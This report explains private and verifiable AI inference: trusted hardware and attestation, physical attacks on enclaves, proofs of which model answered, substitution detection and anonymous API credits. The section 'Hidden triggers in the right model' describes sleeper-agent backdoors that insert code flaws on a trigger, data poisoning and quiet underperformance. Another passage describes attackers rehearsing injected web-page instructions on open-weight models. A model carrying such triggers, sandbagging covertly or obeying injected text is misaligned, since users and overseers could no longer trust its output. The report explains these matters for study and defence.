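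### From the user's device to the model and back

Suppose a user wants a strong remote model to explain a letter from her doctor. The request goes through six steps:

1. Her device gets an encryption key for the remote TEE. In Secure Minions, the two sides create fresh keys for each session, so a thief who later steals a long-term key can't decrypt old conversations.
2. The remote hardware sends its attestation. In Secure Minions, both the processor and the GPU have to prove that they are genuine and running in their protected mode.
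3. Her device compares the software's hash in the attestation with a published record of approved software.
4. If they match, her device encrypts the letter and her question and sends them.
5. The TEE decrypts them, the model writes its answer, and the TEE encrypts the answer before it leaves.
6. The server deletes the letter, the question and the answer.

The two systems differ most in the third step. Hazy Research computed the expected hash once and published it, so users have to take the team's word that the program behind it is safe. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log of software releases that Apple can add to but can't delete from unnoticed. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose software matches a release in the log. If Apple made a special version of the software to spy on one patient, her phone wouldn't send data to servers running it unless Apple also put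 that version in the log, where outsiders could find it. Apple could still release bad software, but the log makes it much harder to do so in secret.

Apple also goes further on deletion, which Hazy Research doesn't list among its prototype's steps. Apple's servers delete the data after returning the answer. They also discard their disk's encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. Engineers can't access the servers remotely, even during an outage, and the servers have no general-purpose logging that could accidentally record a request.

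The security company Trail of Bits called the design far better than many others when Apple announced it. But Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) adds that the promise to leave no trace can hold only if Apple uses the servers for inference and not for training. Training models on the requests would leave some of the data in the weights.

### If the device skips the check

Without attestation, the operator could replace the TEE with an ordinary server and supply its own key. The device would encrypt the doctor's letter with that key, so the operator could decrypt it, store a copy and pass it to the model. The user would get a normal answer and have no reason to suspect anything.

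The device has to check which program is running as well as whether the hardware is genuine, because a real TEE can run a program that saves every request, and its attestation will give that program's hash accurately. The device has to compare the hash with the published record and refuse to send anything if they don't match. It also has to confirm that the encryption key belongs to the attested machine. Otherwise the operator could forward a valid attestation from a real TEE and attach its own key.

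It matters who supplies the software that checks attestations. Buterin recommends TEEs provided that users verify the signatures locally. If a provider's web page did the checking, the provider could change the page to accept anything. Apple wrote both the server software and the iPhone software that checks it, so a user who distrusts Apple gains less assurance than the cryptography seems to offer. AppleInsider reported that Apple had published part of this software, the source code for creating and checking attestations, under a licence that allows analysis but little else.

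### How much it slows the model

The model inside a TEE works on unencrypted data, so the GPU's calculations run at normal speed. The delay comes from encrypting everything that passes between the CPU and the GPU, including the many small instructions the CPU sends. A large model spends more time calculating for each instruction, so the same delay is a smaller share of the total running time.

Hazy Research measured the TEE's slowdown on an H100 with models of three sizes. When the server handled 4 to 16 requests at once, the TEE slowed a 3-billion-parameter model by about 28.5% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 4.6%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the number of requests answered per second fell by 0.3%, averaged over different loads. Checking the attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. A user would notice this delay when asking one quick question but probably not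 during a long conversation.

These results are encouraging, but Buterin's laptop can already run a model of about 32 billion parameters. People need remote inference for much larger models. Providers usually split those across several GPUs, and the experiment didn't measure how much protecting the traffic between the GPUs slows inference. The slowdown also grew considerably when the server handled 32 or more requests at once. The researchers consider such loads unusual for chat, but a provider might choose them to save money.

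Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs also support this protected mode. Google Cloud began offering them in June 2026. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) promise "minimal performance impact", but they give no measurements, and both work on the product at Google. Apple's decision to run its new assistant on Blackwell GPUs is better evidence that the slowdown is tolerable, at least for a company with Apple's budget.

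### Who offers it, and what outsiders can inspect

By November 2026 Apple offered private remote inference to iPhone owners. Its new assistant, Siri AI, began a public test in September, and the assistant's most capable model runs on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). Siri as a whole handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, but Apple hasn't said how many use the new features or leave the phone. Apple was keeping its own servers running alongside Google's (InfoQ, 2026).

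Google and Microsoft mostly sell components for private inference to other businesses. Google Cloud rents out machines with protected GPUs and has published free software that encrypts prompts from the user's device to the TEE. Microsoft's Azure runs the attested language-model service that Bicakci described, and it supplied the machines for Secure Minions. Someone who uses a small company's private chatbot may therefore depend on one of these larger companies without knowing it.

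Outsiders can inspect some of the software. The details below on Google's and Microsoft's own machines come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Its author works at Ritual, a company building a ledger that relies on TEEs.

| Service | What outsiders can inspect | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's service on its own chips | Every release in compiled form, and source code for some security-critical parts | The rest of the source code |
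| Apple's service on Google Cloud | Apple promised every release in compiled form, and Google an open-source host system | Apple planned the updated security guide for late 2026 |
| Google Cloud's own protected machines | Startup software in compiled form | What that software does, since Google hasn't published its source |
| Microsoft Azure | Source code for the layer beneath the customer's system | Whether the running copy comes from that source |

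Experts can analyse compiled software only slowly because it consists of instructions for the processor. Apple has helped them by publishing tools that run a copy of its server software on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also offers researchers rewards for finding flaws, which AppleInsider reported start at $50,000. But Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. An iPhone could therefore trust a release for almost three months before anyone outside Apple had examined it.

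Siri AI wasn't available on iPhones in the European Union or on any device in China when it launched. In ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*, the analyst Ben Wood attributes the European absence to a dispute over EU rules and describes Private Cloud Compute as completely closed off. That description is too strong if he means that outsiders can't inspect the service. It is fairer if he means that users have little control over it, since they have to buy an Apple device and can't choose a different model or run Apple's servers themselves.

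### Whom the user still has to trust

Private remote inference depends first on trust in the chipmakers, because a device accepts an attestation only if the signature traces back to them. Hazy Research jokes that it trusts "Jensen and Lisa", the heads of Nvidia and AMD. If a chipmaker leaked its master keys or built in a secret way to read memory, the procedure would still appear to work.

The user also has to trust whoever wrote the software that starts the machine and the software that reads her request, unless she or someone she relies on has examined it. Secure Minions was supposed to protect users from the cloud provider, but it had to run on Azure's closed software, and the paper concedes that its demonstration therefore requires trust in Microsoft. The forum post describes a similar weakness at Google, whose protected machines load some unsigned startup data. A malicious insider, or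 Google under a government order, could in principle use that data to insert a backdoor.

Apple tried to cover this layer when it moved to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple's promises of inspection and no privileged access apply to everything from the startup software to the programs that handle requests. For parts that could leak user data, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent manufacturers, so a key stolen from one chipmaker wouldn't be enough to forge it. Apple phased in these protections during a trial over the summer.

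Finally, the user has to trust whoever physically holds the machine. Attestation identifies the chip and the program but usually not the machine's location. According to the forum post, an attestation from one of Google's Intel-based machines looks the same as one from a computer in somebody's basement. Intel has designed a way for a data centre's owner to sign for the chips it controls, but the software for using it hadn't been released when the post appeared.

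### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks that showed why the physical security of the building housing a server matters. Each involved placing a small device between the server's processor and its memory. The equipment for two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, cost about $1,000, and the attacks took less than an hour with physical access.

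Intel makes two kinds of TEE: SGX for parts of a program and TDX for a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer). AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Memory | Main products affected | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Ability to read and change protected memory |
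| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly Nvidia's protected GPUs | Encryption keys, including some attestation keys |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted result is identical both times. An attacker who watches the memory for long enough can work out some of the encrypted values. The shortcut saves time and space, and it is safe against an attacker who sees the memory only once.

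A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than one stolen document because whoever has it can make an unprotected computer pass for a genuine TEE. The user's device will then complete every check and send the letter to the attacker. TEE.fail forged an Intel attestation that received Intel's highest trust rating even though its software hashes were meaningless. The Hacker News (2025) reported that stolen keys could also defeat Nvidia's protection and let an attacker run AI models without a TEE. It reported no known case of criminals using the attack.

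The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new attack doesn't change the company's view that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, and AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice about the technique behind Battering RAM. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that people with physical access are exactly the attackers a TEE should keep out.

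He has a point, since customers use a TEE mainly because somebody else has the machine. But an intruder can't easily get past the guards and fingerprint readers at Google and spend fifteen minutes inside a server. Schneier notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. The operator's own staff are better placed to try the attack, though a company caught doing so would lose customers who had paid for privacy.

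Later fixes have been partial. Intel says an optional mode on its newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM because the processor can detect some changes to its memory. In an April 2026 technical paper, Intel (2026) still rates its protection of secrets against physical attacks as only "partial". The paper suggests that programs mix fresh random values into sensitive data each time they write it, which takes extra memory. AMD issued updates in December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But an update can't repair how existing chips encrypt memory, so servers vulnerable to TEE.fail will stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

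Apple planned for physical attackers from the start. It photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution before sealing them, and it keeps a public ledger of the Google machines that belong to its service. It also limits what an attacker can gain by hijacking one server. Each request omits the user's identity, a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the phone encrypts the request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. As a hypothetical example, if Apple had 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 10 of them, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 1% of requests and couldn't choose whose.

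The attacks did more damage to the idea of private AI without large companies. Several ledger projects had let strangers contribute computers and relied on attestation to prevent cheating. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join a test version of one such network, Secret Network, and received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys. They advised these projects to restrict who could join. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already did so or began to.

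A TEE therefore protects users best in a guarded data centre, which usually belongs to a large company. It would do much less for the group of friends who share a computer, because the friend who keeps it at home has the time and access these attacks require.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would remove the need to trust the hardware with secrets, because it lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. As a simplified example, suppose a user wants a server to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. She multiplies both by a secret number, 7, and sends 21 and 35. The server returns their sum, 56, which she divides by 7 to get 8. The server can also multiply the two numbers and return 735, which she divides by 7 twice to get 15.

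Anyone could break this toy code, so real FHE also adds random errors to the encrypted numbers. The errors grow with each calculation, and the server has to reduce them regularly without seeing the data, which takes a lot of computation. A language model needs billions of multiplications for each token. It also uses some operations other than addition and multiplication, which FHE has to approximate.

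Hazy Research says that existing privacy techniques other than TEEs either make answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin argues that FHE is still so expensive that anyone who can afford to use it to run a model remotely can also afford to run the model at home. He doesn't give a figure, but it is possible to calculate how high the cost must be for his claim to hold.

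Suppose an ordinary answer from a large model costs the provider 1 cent and takes 10 seconds, and FHE multiplies both by the same factor. The last column uses the rough estimate in *Conversations-32* that hardware that matches a top cloud subscription costs $250,000.

| FHE multiplies cost and time by | Cost of one answer | Waiting time | Answers that cost as much as the home hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
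| 10 | 10 cents | Under 2 minutes | 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | $10 | Almost 3 hours | 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | About 4 months | 25 |

At a factor of a million, Buterin is right for practical purposes, because hardly anyone would wait four months for a reply. At a thousand, he is right about everyday chat and about small models. Someone who asks 20 questions a day at $10 each would spend $2,500, the price of a gaming GPU, in less than two weeks. But a patient with one important question could pay $10 and wait three hours, though she couldn't afford $250,000 of hardware. So his claim is true of every user only if the factor is well above a thousand.

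The claim also leaves out models that nobody can download. A company could use FHE to answer questions with its secret model without reading the questions, and users couldn't run that model at home however much they spent on hardware. They would still need a separate proof that the company had run the model it advertised.

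## Proving which model produced an answer

In October 2026, a customer who paid for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, could get answers from Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B instead. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found the swap at one of the providers on OpenRouter. The model's output identified it as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma's tokenizer. The provider may have made a mistake, since Maverick uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token and Gemma isn't clearly cheaper to run. Either way, the customer got the wrong model, and a more careful provider would have been harder to catch.

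### How often it happens

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) counts any undisclosed change of model as substitution, from rounding the weights more coarsely to using an unrelated model. Researchers usually look for substitution by comparing a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could come from the same source. Parikh notes that the test found differences at 11 of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models.

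Some of those 11 providers may have run the right weights but added a hidden system prompt, which also changes the answers. *AgentProv* (2026) looked for such prompts at nine OpenRouter services by comparing the number of tokens each one reported with the number sent. Five showed signs of a hidden prompt, and the equality test rejected all five. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* also found that the test wrongly rejected genuine models 67% of the time when they had an added prompt.

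Parikh's own test compares a model's answers to one-word questions, such as "Name a smell", with profiles of 94 models. Most models give the same popular answers, but each also has unusual ones it tends to repeat, such as "petrichor" where the others give "lavender". With forty answers, the test identifies the right model 92.5% of the time, against about 1% by chance.

Parikh spent $7.20 testing 96 services offering 13 open models, and 92 matched the model they claimed. Of the other four, one was the Gemma swap, one seems to have run the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained. This is reassuring about crude swaps, but the test could easily miss a provider that rounds the weights more coarsely or switches models only at busy times.

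Unofficial resellers did much worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that sell cheap access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the makers don't offer them. Researchers had used 17 of these services in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models sold by three popular resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google but only about 37% through the resellers, which is a serious problem whatever the cause. The researchers caution that a failed identity check supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it.

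None of these studies could show whether OpenAI or Google serves its own closed models honestly, because each company's service is the only source of answers to compare against.

### Why honest providers give different answers

The simplest check would be to rerun a question on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers word for word, but many honest providers would fail it because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B, with deliberate randomness turned off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts.

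The same model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Different GPUs add in different orders, and a single GPU may change its order when it handles more requests at once. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text.

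Developers can remove this variation by fixing the order of every addition or by using only whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a whole-number version of Qwen2.5 32B. It took 1.86 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and write 16 more, compared with about 1.06 seconds for a standard fast system doing nearly the same work. The conversion also changed the model's most likely next token at about 14% of positions. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Exact repeatability is therefore practical, but a provider has to build its service around it.

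### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof that a model produced an answer takes four steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them. It can't later find different weights that match.
2. Software turns the model's calculations into equations between whole numbers. Tables of permitted inputs and outputs cover the operations that aren't simple arithmetic.
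3. The provider runs the model, records the intermediate results, and computes a proof that they satisfy every equation.
4. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the question and the answer.

Checking can be much faster than computing because a random test catches almost any error. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies the second table by them:

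5 × 1 + 6 × 10 = 65 and 7 × 1 + 8 × 10 = 87

Multiplying the first table by 65 and 87 gives 239 and 543. If the claim is true, multiplying the claimed result by 1 and 10 must give the same two numbers, and it does. If the provider had claimed 23 instead of 22, the checker would have got 249 instead of 239.

Multiplying two tables with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns each takes 125 billion multiplications by the ordinary method, while this check takes 75 million. Modern proof systems extend the idea so that the checker doesn't need to see the tables. If the provider knew the random numbers in advance, it could choose errors that cancel out, so the software derives the numbers from a hash of the record the provider has already committed to.

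zkLLM, published in 2024, brought such proofs to models of a useful size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured it on Llama 2 7B, where it took 388 seconds to produce a proof and about 2.4 seconds to check one. Two systems released in November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and Solberg's system is called Sable. The figures below come from Solberg's comparison.

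| System | Model | Tokens in the test | Proving time | Time per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | 803 s | 392 ms | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | 9 ms | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 23 ms | No |

The three systems ran on different GPUs and prove different things. FlashProve normally checks one token per request, though an optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stopped and any random choices made in generating it. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. Sable therefore suits auditors of open models, while a company with a secret model would need something like FlashProve.

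Both are expensive. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as an ordinary system needs to process the same text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents in rented GPU time and takes up 135 MiB. A patient might pay that for an important medical answer, but few people would pay it to look up a train time. Proving is quickly getting faster, though. By Anthropic's account, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, and FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

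FlashProve's proof is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security. The security proofs don't cover the fast checking program that people would normally use, and the team doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol and the code agree in every detail. Infobae adds that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

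A bigger obstacle is that FlashProve proves the output of a whole-number version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from an ordinary system matched that version's preferred token at every position. To use these proofs, a company would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version, and Anthropic hasn't announced plans to do this with Claude.

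*FlashProve-Next*, a proposal by an independent researcher, would leave the ordinary service unchanged. The provider commits to a record of its calculations, then proves a random sample of them, allowing for rounding differences. If a fraction *f* of the calculations is wrong, *k* checks find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Ten checks would catch a provider 99.9% of the time if half of its calculations were wrong, but only 10% if 1% were. The proposal uses 315 checks because a dishonest provider could keep retrying in private until the sample missed its errors.

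At the method's default settings, a provider could do almost half of the calculations wrongly and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The main test also took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the method is far from able to prove which model a frontier company serves.

### Two providers and a referee

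Proofs are unnecessary if at least one honest party is willing to repeat the work. In *Verde* (2025), a protocol from the machine-learning company Gensyn, two or more providers run the same job. The customer accepts the results if they match; otherwise, a referee works out who is wrong without repeating the whole job.

Suppose two providers each generate a 1,024-token answer, and the answers differ. Each token is one step, and after every step both providers save a hash of everything the model needs to continue. Their hashes match at step 0, because they started with the same weights and prompt, but differ at step 1,024. The referee compares the hashes at the halfway point. If they match, the records first diverge in the second half. Otherwise, they first diverge in the first half. The search below assumes one provider made a mistake at step 700 and the records differ from then on.

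| Round | Step compared | Hashes | Where the error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Match | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Match | 700 |

Each round halves the range, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one, and a job of a million steps would need only 20 rounds. The referee then narrows the dispute within step 700 to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Both providers agree on the operation's inputs, so the referee runs it and checks whose output is right.

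The method takes at least twice as much computation as running the model once, because two providers do the work. *Verde* puts the total at less than ten times, which is still much less than a cryptographic proof requires. Part of the extra computation goes to making the results repeatable, because otherwise two honest providers with different GPUs would keep accusing each other of cheating. Gensyn's RepOps library gives identical results on different hardware and covers the operations that the Llama models need.

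A referee can't help if all the providers substitute the same cheaper model, since there will be no dispute to settle. Each provider needs the weights, so the method is little use to customers of closed models. It suits networks where strangers rent out computers to run open models. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agents, includes a registry for recording the results of such checks, but the registry is still unused.

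### Fingerprints that allow for rounding

Another approach is to accept small rounding differences and look for larger ones. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider saves a compressed record of some of the model's intermediate values, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for a 1,000-token answer. A checker with the same weights runs the finished answer through the model and compares the values. In the paper's tests, this method detected changes to the model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms.

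Checking is fast because the checker already has the whole answer and can process its tokens together, whereas the provider had to generate them one at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model using strangers' computers, reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generation. The organisers can also check a random sample of the work and penalise cheating. If cheating saves 10 cents per batch and they inspect one batch in twenty, a penalty above $2 makes cheating unprofitable on average.

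These fingerprints alone don't prove that the advertised model generated the answer. A dishonest provider could generate it with a cheap model, run the finished text through the advertised one, and save the genuine fingerprints from that run. INTELLECT-2's organisers therefore also check how the provider picked each token.

*DiFR* (2025) describes two tests. Token-DiFR checks whether the claimed model would have produced the tokens in the answer, given the random seed the provider used. Activation-DiFR compares the model's internal values after the provider and the tester have compressed them in the same random way. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Activation-DiFR needed only two output tokens to detect weights rounded to 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999. Given one honest and one altered sample picked at random, the test would therefore rate the altered one as more suspicious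 more than 99.9% of the time. The AUC doesn't give the rate of false accusations against honest providers, which depends on where the tester sets the threshold.

Most providers don't publish fingerprints, so a customer may have only the text to go on. *API-TAIL* (2026), designed for this situation, measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, makes a single adjustment for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that still look odd. In 13 of 16 tests, 200 requests costing less than 16 cents gave it at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that swapped the model in 10% of cases. In one of the other three tests, it caught nothing, even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous version of the same model, which a provider might be tempted to use.

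The test also flagged honest services up to 6.9% of the time. Suppose that one service in a hundred cheats, which is roughly what Parikh confirmed, and that the test catches 90% of cheats. Among 10,000 services, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag as many as 683. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to accuse anyone.

TOPLOC, DiFR and API-TAIL all require the checker to have the model's weights. A company with a closed model would have to give the weights to an auditor that both the company and its customers trust.

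### Hidden triggers in the right model

None of these methods would reveal a backdoor. If a model's maker trained it to choose a particular ticket seller whenever a request mentioned a certain employer, that behavior would be in the weights. The commitment would cover it, and every proof would still be valid.

In January 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic described models they had deliberately trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked it could teach them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

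Someone other than the maker might also plant a trigger by publishing text that ends up in the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on far more text. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment did not show whether so few documents could plant a more dangerous one.

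Detection works best when testers know what they are looking for. A few months after Hubinger's paper, Anthropic researchers showed that a simple detector could predict from those models' internal values when they were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. But their colleagues had planted the triggers, and a trigger from an unknown attacker might look different inside the model. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that testers can use without knowing the trigger in advance. It searches open-weight models for traces of memorised poisoned training data and unusual internal patterns. It works best if the trigger always produces the same output, so it might miss a model that inserts a different flaw into each program.

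A clean scan can't rule out a trigger either. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. For some simple kinds of model, even inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor.

Triggers can also sit outside the weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Anthropic's disclosure in June 2026 that its Fable model would quietly perform worse if a separate classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. A proof that covered only Fable's weights would not cover the classifier. A broader proof could, but customers would still need to know the rule, and in this case they knew it because Anthropic had told them.

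### Buterin's open-model dilemma

Publishing the weights lets anyone scan them for triggers, but it also helps attackers. In his January 2024 essay, Buterin described this dilemma for smart contracts that let a model make decisions, such as whether to pay an insurance claim. Outsiders can't check how a closed model works and have to trust its owner, but an attacker can download an open model, test different wordings until one fools it, and then use that wording on the real system.

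Suppose one false claim in 10,000 would fool the model. With a copy of the model, an attacker could try tens of thousands of false claims overnight for the price of the electricity. If the model were secret and each person could submit only 100 claims, the attacker would have about a 1% chance of success. Secrecy gives less protection if the model resembles an open one, because a trick that works on one model often works on another.

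Zero-knowledge proofs could show claimants that the same model had judged everyone, while the owner kept its weights secret. The owner would publish a commitment to the weights and attach a proof to every decision. Attackers would have no copy of the model to practise on. But the proofs wouldn't show that the model was fair. Independent auditors could examine it in private before the owner published the commitment, but claimants would have to trust the auditors, who might miss a hidden trigger.

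People who run open models at home face the other half of the dilemma, because attackers can run the same models. Someone who plants instructions in a web page can test them on the weights that Buterin's laptop assistant uses, and publish the page only once they work. This makes the fixed limits Buterin put around the model more important, because an attacker who has practised on a copy still can't click "approve" on his screen.

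## Anonymous prepaid credits for AI services

A TEE can hide a request from the company that runs the model, but the company usually still knows who paid for it. Customers sign up with an email address and a bank card, and every request they send is linked to that account. *ZK API Usage Credits* proposes a way to separate the payment from the requests sent through an API, the connection through which one program uses another's services. Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation and Buterin posted the proposal on an Ethereum research forum in early 2026. A user would deposit money in a smart contract once, then prove with each request that some deposit covers it, without revealing which one.

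The proposal aims to stop providers from building a profile of each customer. One participant in the forum discussion imagined someone who asks an AI about a local restaurant and, in a separate chat, asks how to overthrow the Iranian government. The provider would see both questions but couldn't tell that they came from the same person.

### Spending a $10 deposit

Suppose a user deposits $10 with a provider that charges at most 10 cents a call.

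1. Her device picks a large secret number and hashes it. She sends the hash and the $10 to the smart contract, which adds the hash to a public list of depositors.
2. Her device numbers her calls, starting from 0. For each call it makes a zero-knowledge proof that her hash is on the list and that she has enough credit. It also computes a single-use marker, called a nullifier, from her secret and the call number.
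3. The provider checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its database of used ones. If the nullifier is new, the provider runs the model.
4. The provider works out what the call actually cost and sends her a signed refund ticket for the rest. Her device counts these tickets as credit in later proofs.

Two nullifiers from the same user look like unrelated random numbers. The proof of credit uses this rule:

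(call number + 1) × maximum price ≤ deposit + refunds so far

Without refunds, $10 would buy exactly 100 calls at 10 cents each. If each call actually costs 1 cent, the user gets 9 cents back each time and can make far more calls.

| Call number | Maximum price of all calls so far, including this one | Deposit plus refunds | Can she make the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.10 | $10.00 | Yes |
| 99 | $10.00 | $18.91 | Yes |
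| 500 | $50.10 | $55.00 | Yes |
| 990 | $99.10 | $99.10 | Yes |
| 991 | $99.20 | $99.19 | No |

After 991 calls she has spent $9.91, and the remaining 9 cents can't cover another call at the maximum price.

A former Hugging Face engineer suggested replacing refunds with a few fixed price classes, which would simplify the proofs and reveal less about each request. He thought users would pay 20 to 40% more because they wouldn't use their whole allowance. Later in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion, Buterin estimated that he would pay about a hundred times more. He needed a budget of over $5 to send a request through OpenRouter, although his requests cost about a cent on average. But refunds require some trust, because the provider reports the actual cost and a user can't easily dispute it without giving up her anonymity.

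### Spending the same credit twice

The scheme punishes anyone who uses one call number for two different requests. As a toy example, suppose the user's secret is 7, and her device derives the number 3 from the secret and the call number. With each request, it has to send a hash of the request and the result of this sum:

secret + derived number × hash

If the first request has the hash 2, she sends 7 + 3 × 2 = 13. The provider can't work out her secret from 2 and 13, because a secret of 1 and a derived number of 6 would fit just as well. If she reuses the call number for a request with the hash 4, she sends 7 + 3 × 4 = 19. The result rose by 6 when the hash rose by 2, so the derived number must be 3 and the secret 7.

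Anyone who knows a user's secret can claim her deposit and recompute the nullifiers for all her other calls, so the provider could link her entire history. This is a harsh penalty for a software fault, such as accidentally reusing call numbers after restoring a laptop from an old backup.

The scheme may be too weak against deliberate cheats. Collecting payment after every call would require a ledger transaction each time, so the provider might collect after every ten calls instead. A user could make nine calls, expose her own secret on purpose and try to claim the deposit back before the provider is paid. A participant who had worked on Bitcoin's Lightning payment network thought this would be the rational strategy for an anonymous user. Another suggested freezing the deposit for a while so that the provider could submit its claims first. The original post doesn't describe how the provider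 collects payment, so the scheme is more convincing as a limit on use than as a way to pay.

### Who judges abuse

Users would also put down a second deposit, the policy stake. If a user asked how to build a weapon, the provider could destroy the stake but couldn't keep the money, so it wouldn't profit from false accusations. The ledger would record the nullifier of the offending request and, optionally, a reason or a hash of the evidence.

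The provider therefore decides whether a user loses her stake, and Crapis and Buterin don't describe a way to appeal. They hope the community will monitor how often each provider destroys stakes, but that wouldn't show whether the decisions were fair. Even a good filter would hurt some honest users. If it wrongly flagged one request in 10,000, someone who made 991 requests would have a 9% chance of losing her stake.

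It is also unclear how the smart contract would find the offender's stake, since the nullifier hides the user's identity. One solution might be to make users prove, before they withdraw a stake, that none of their nullifiers is on the list of offences.

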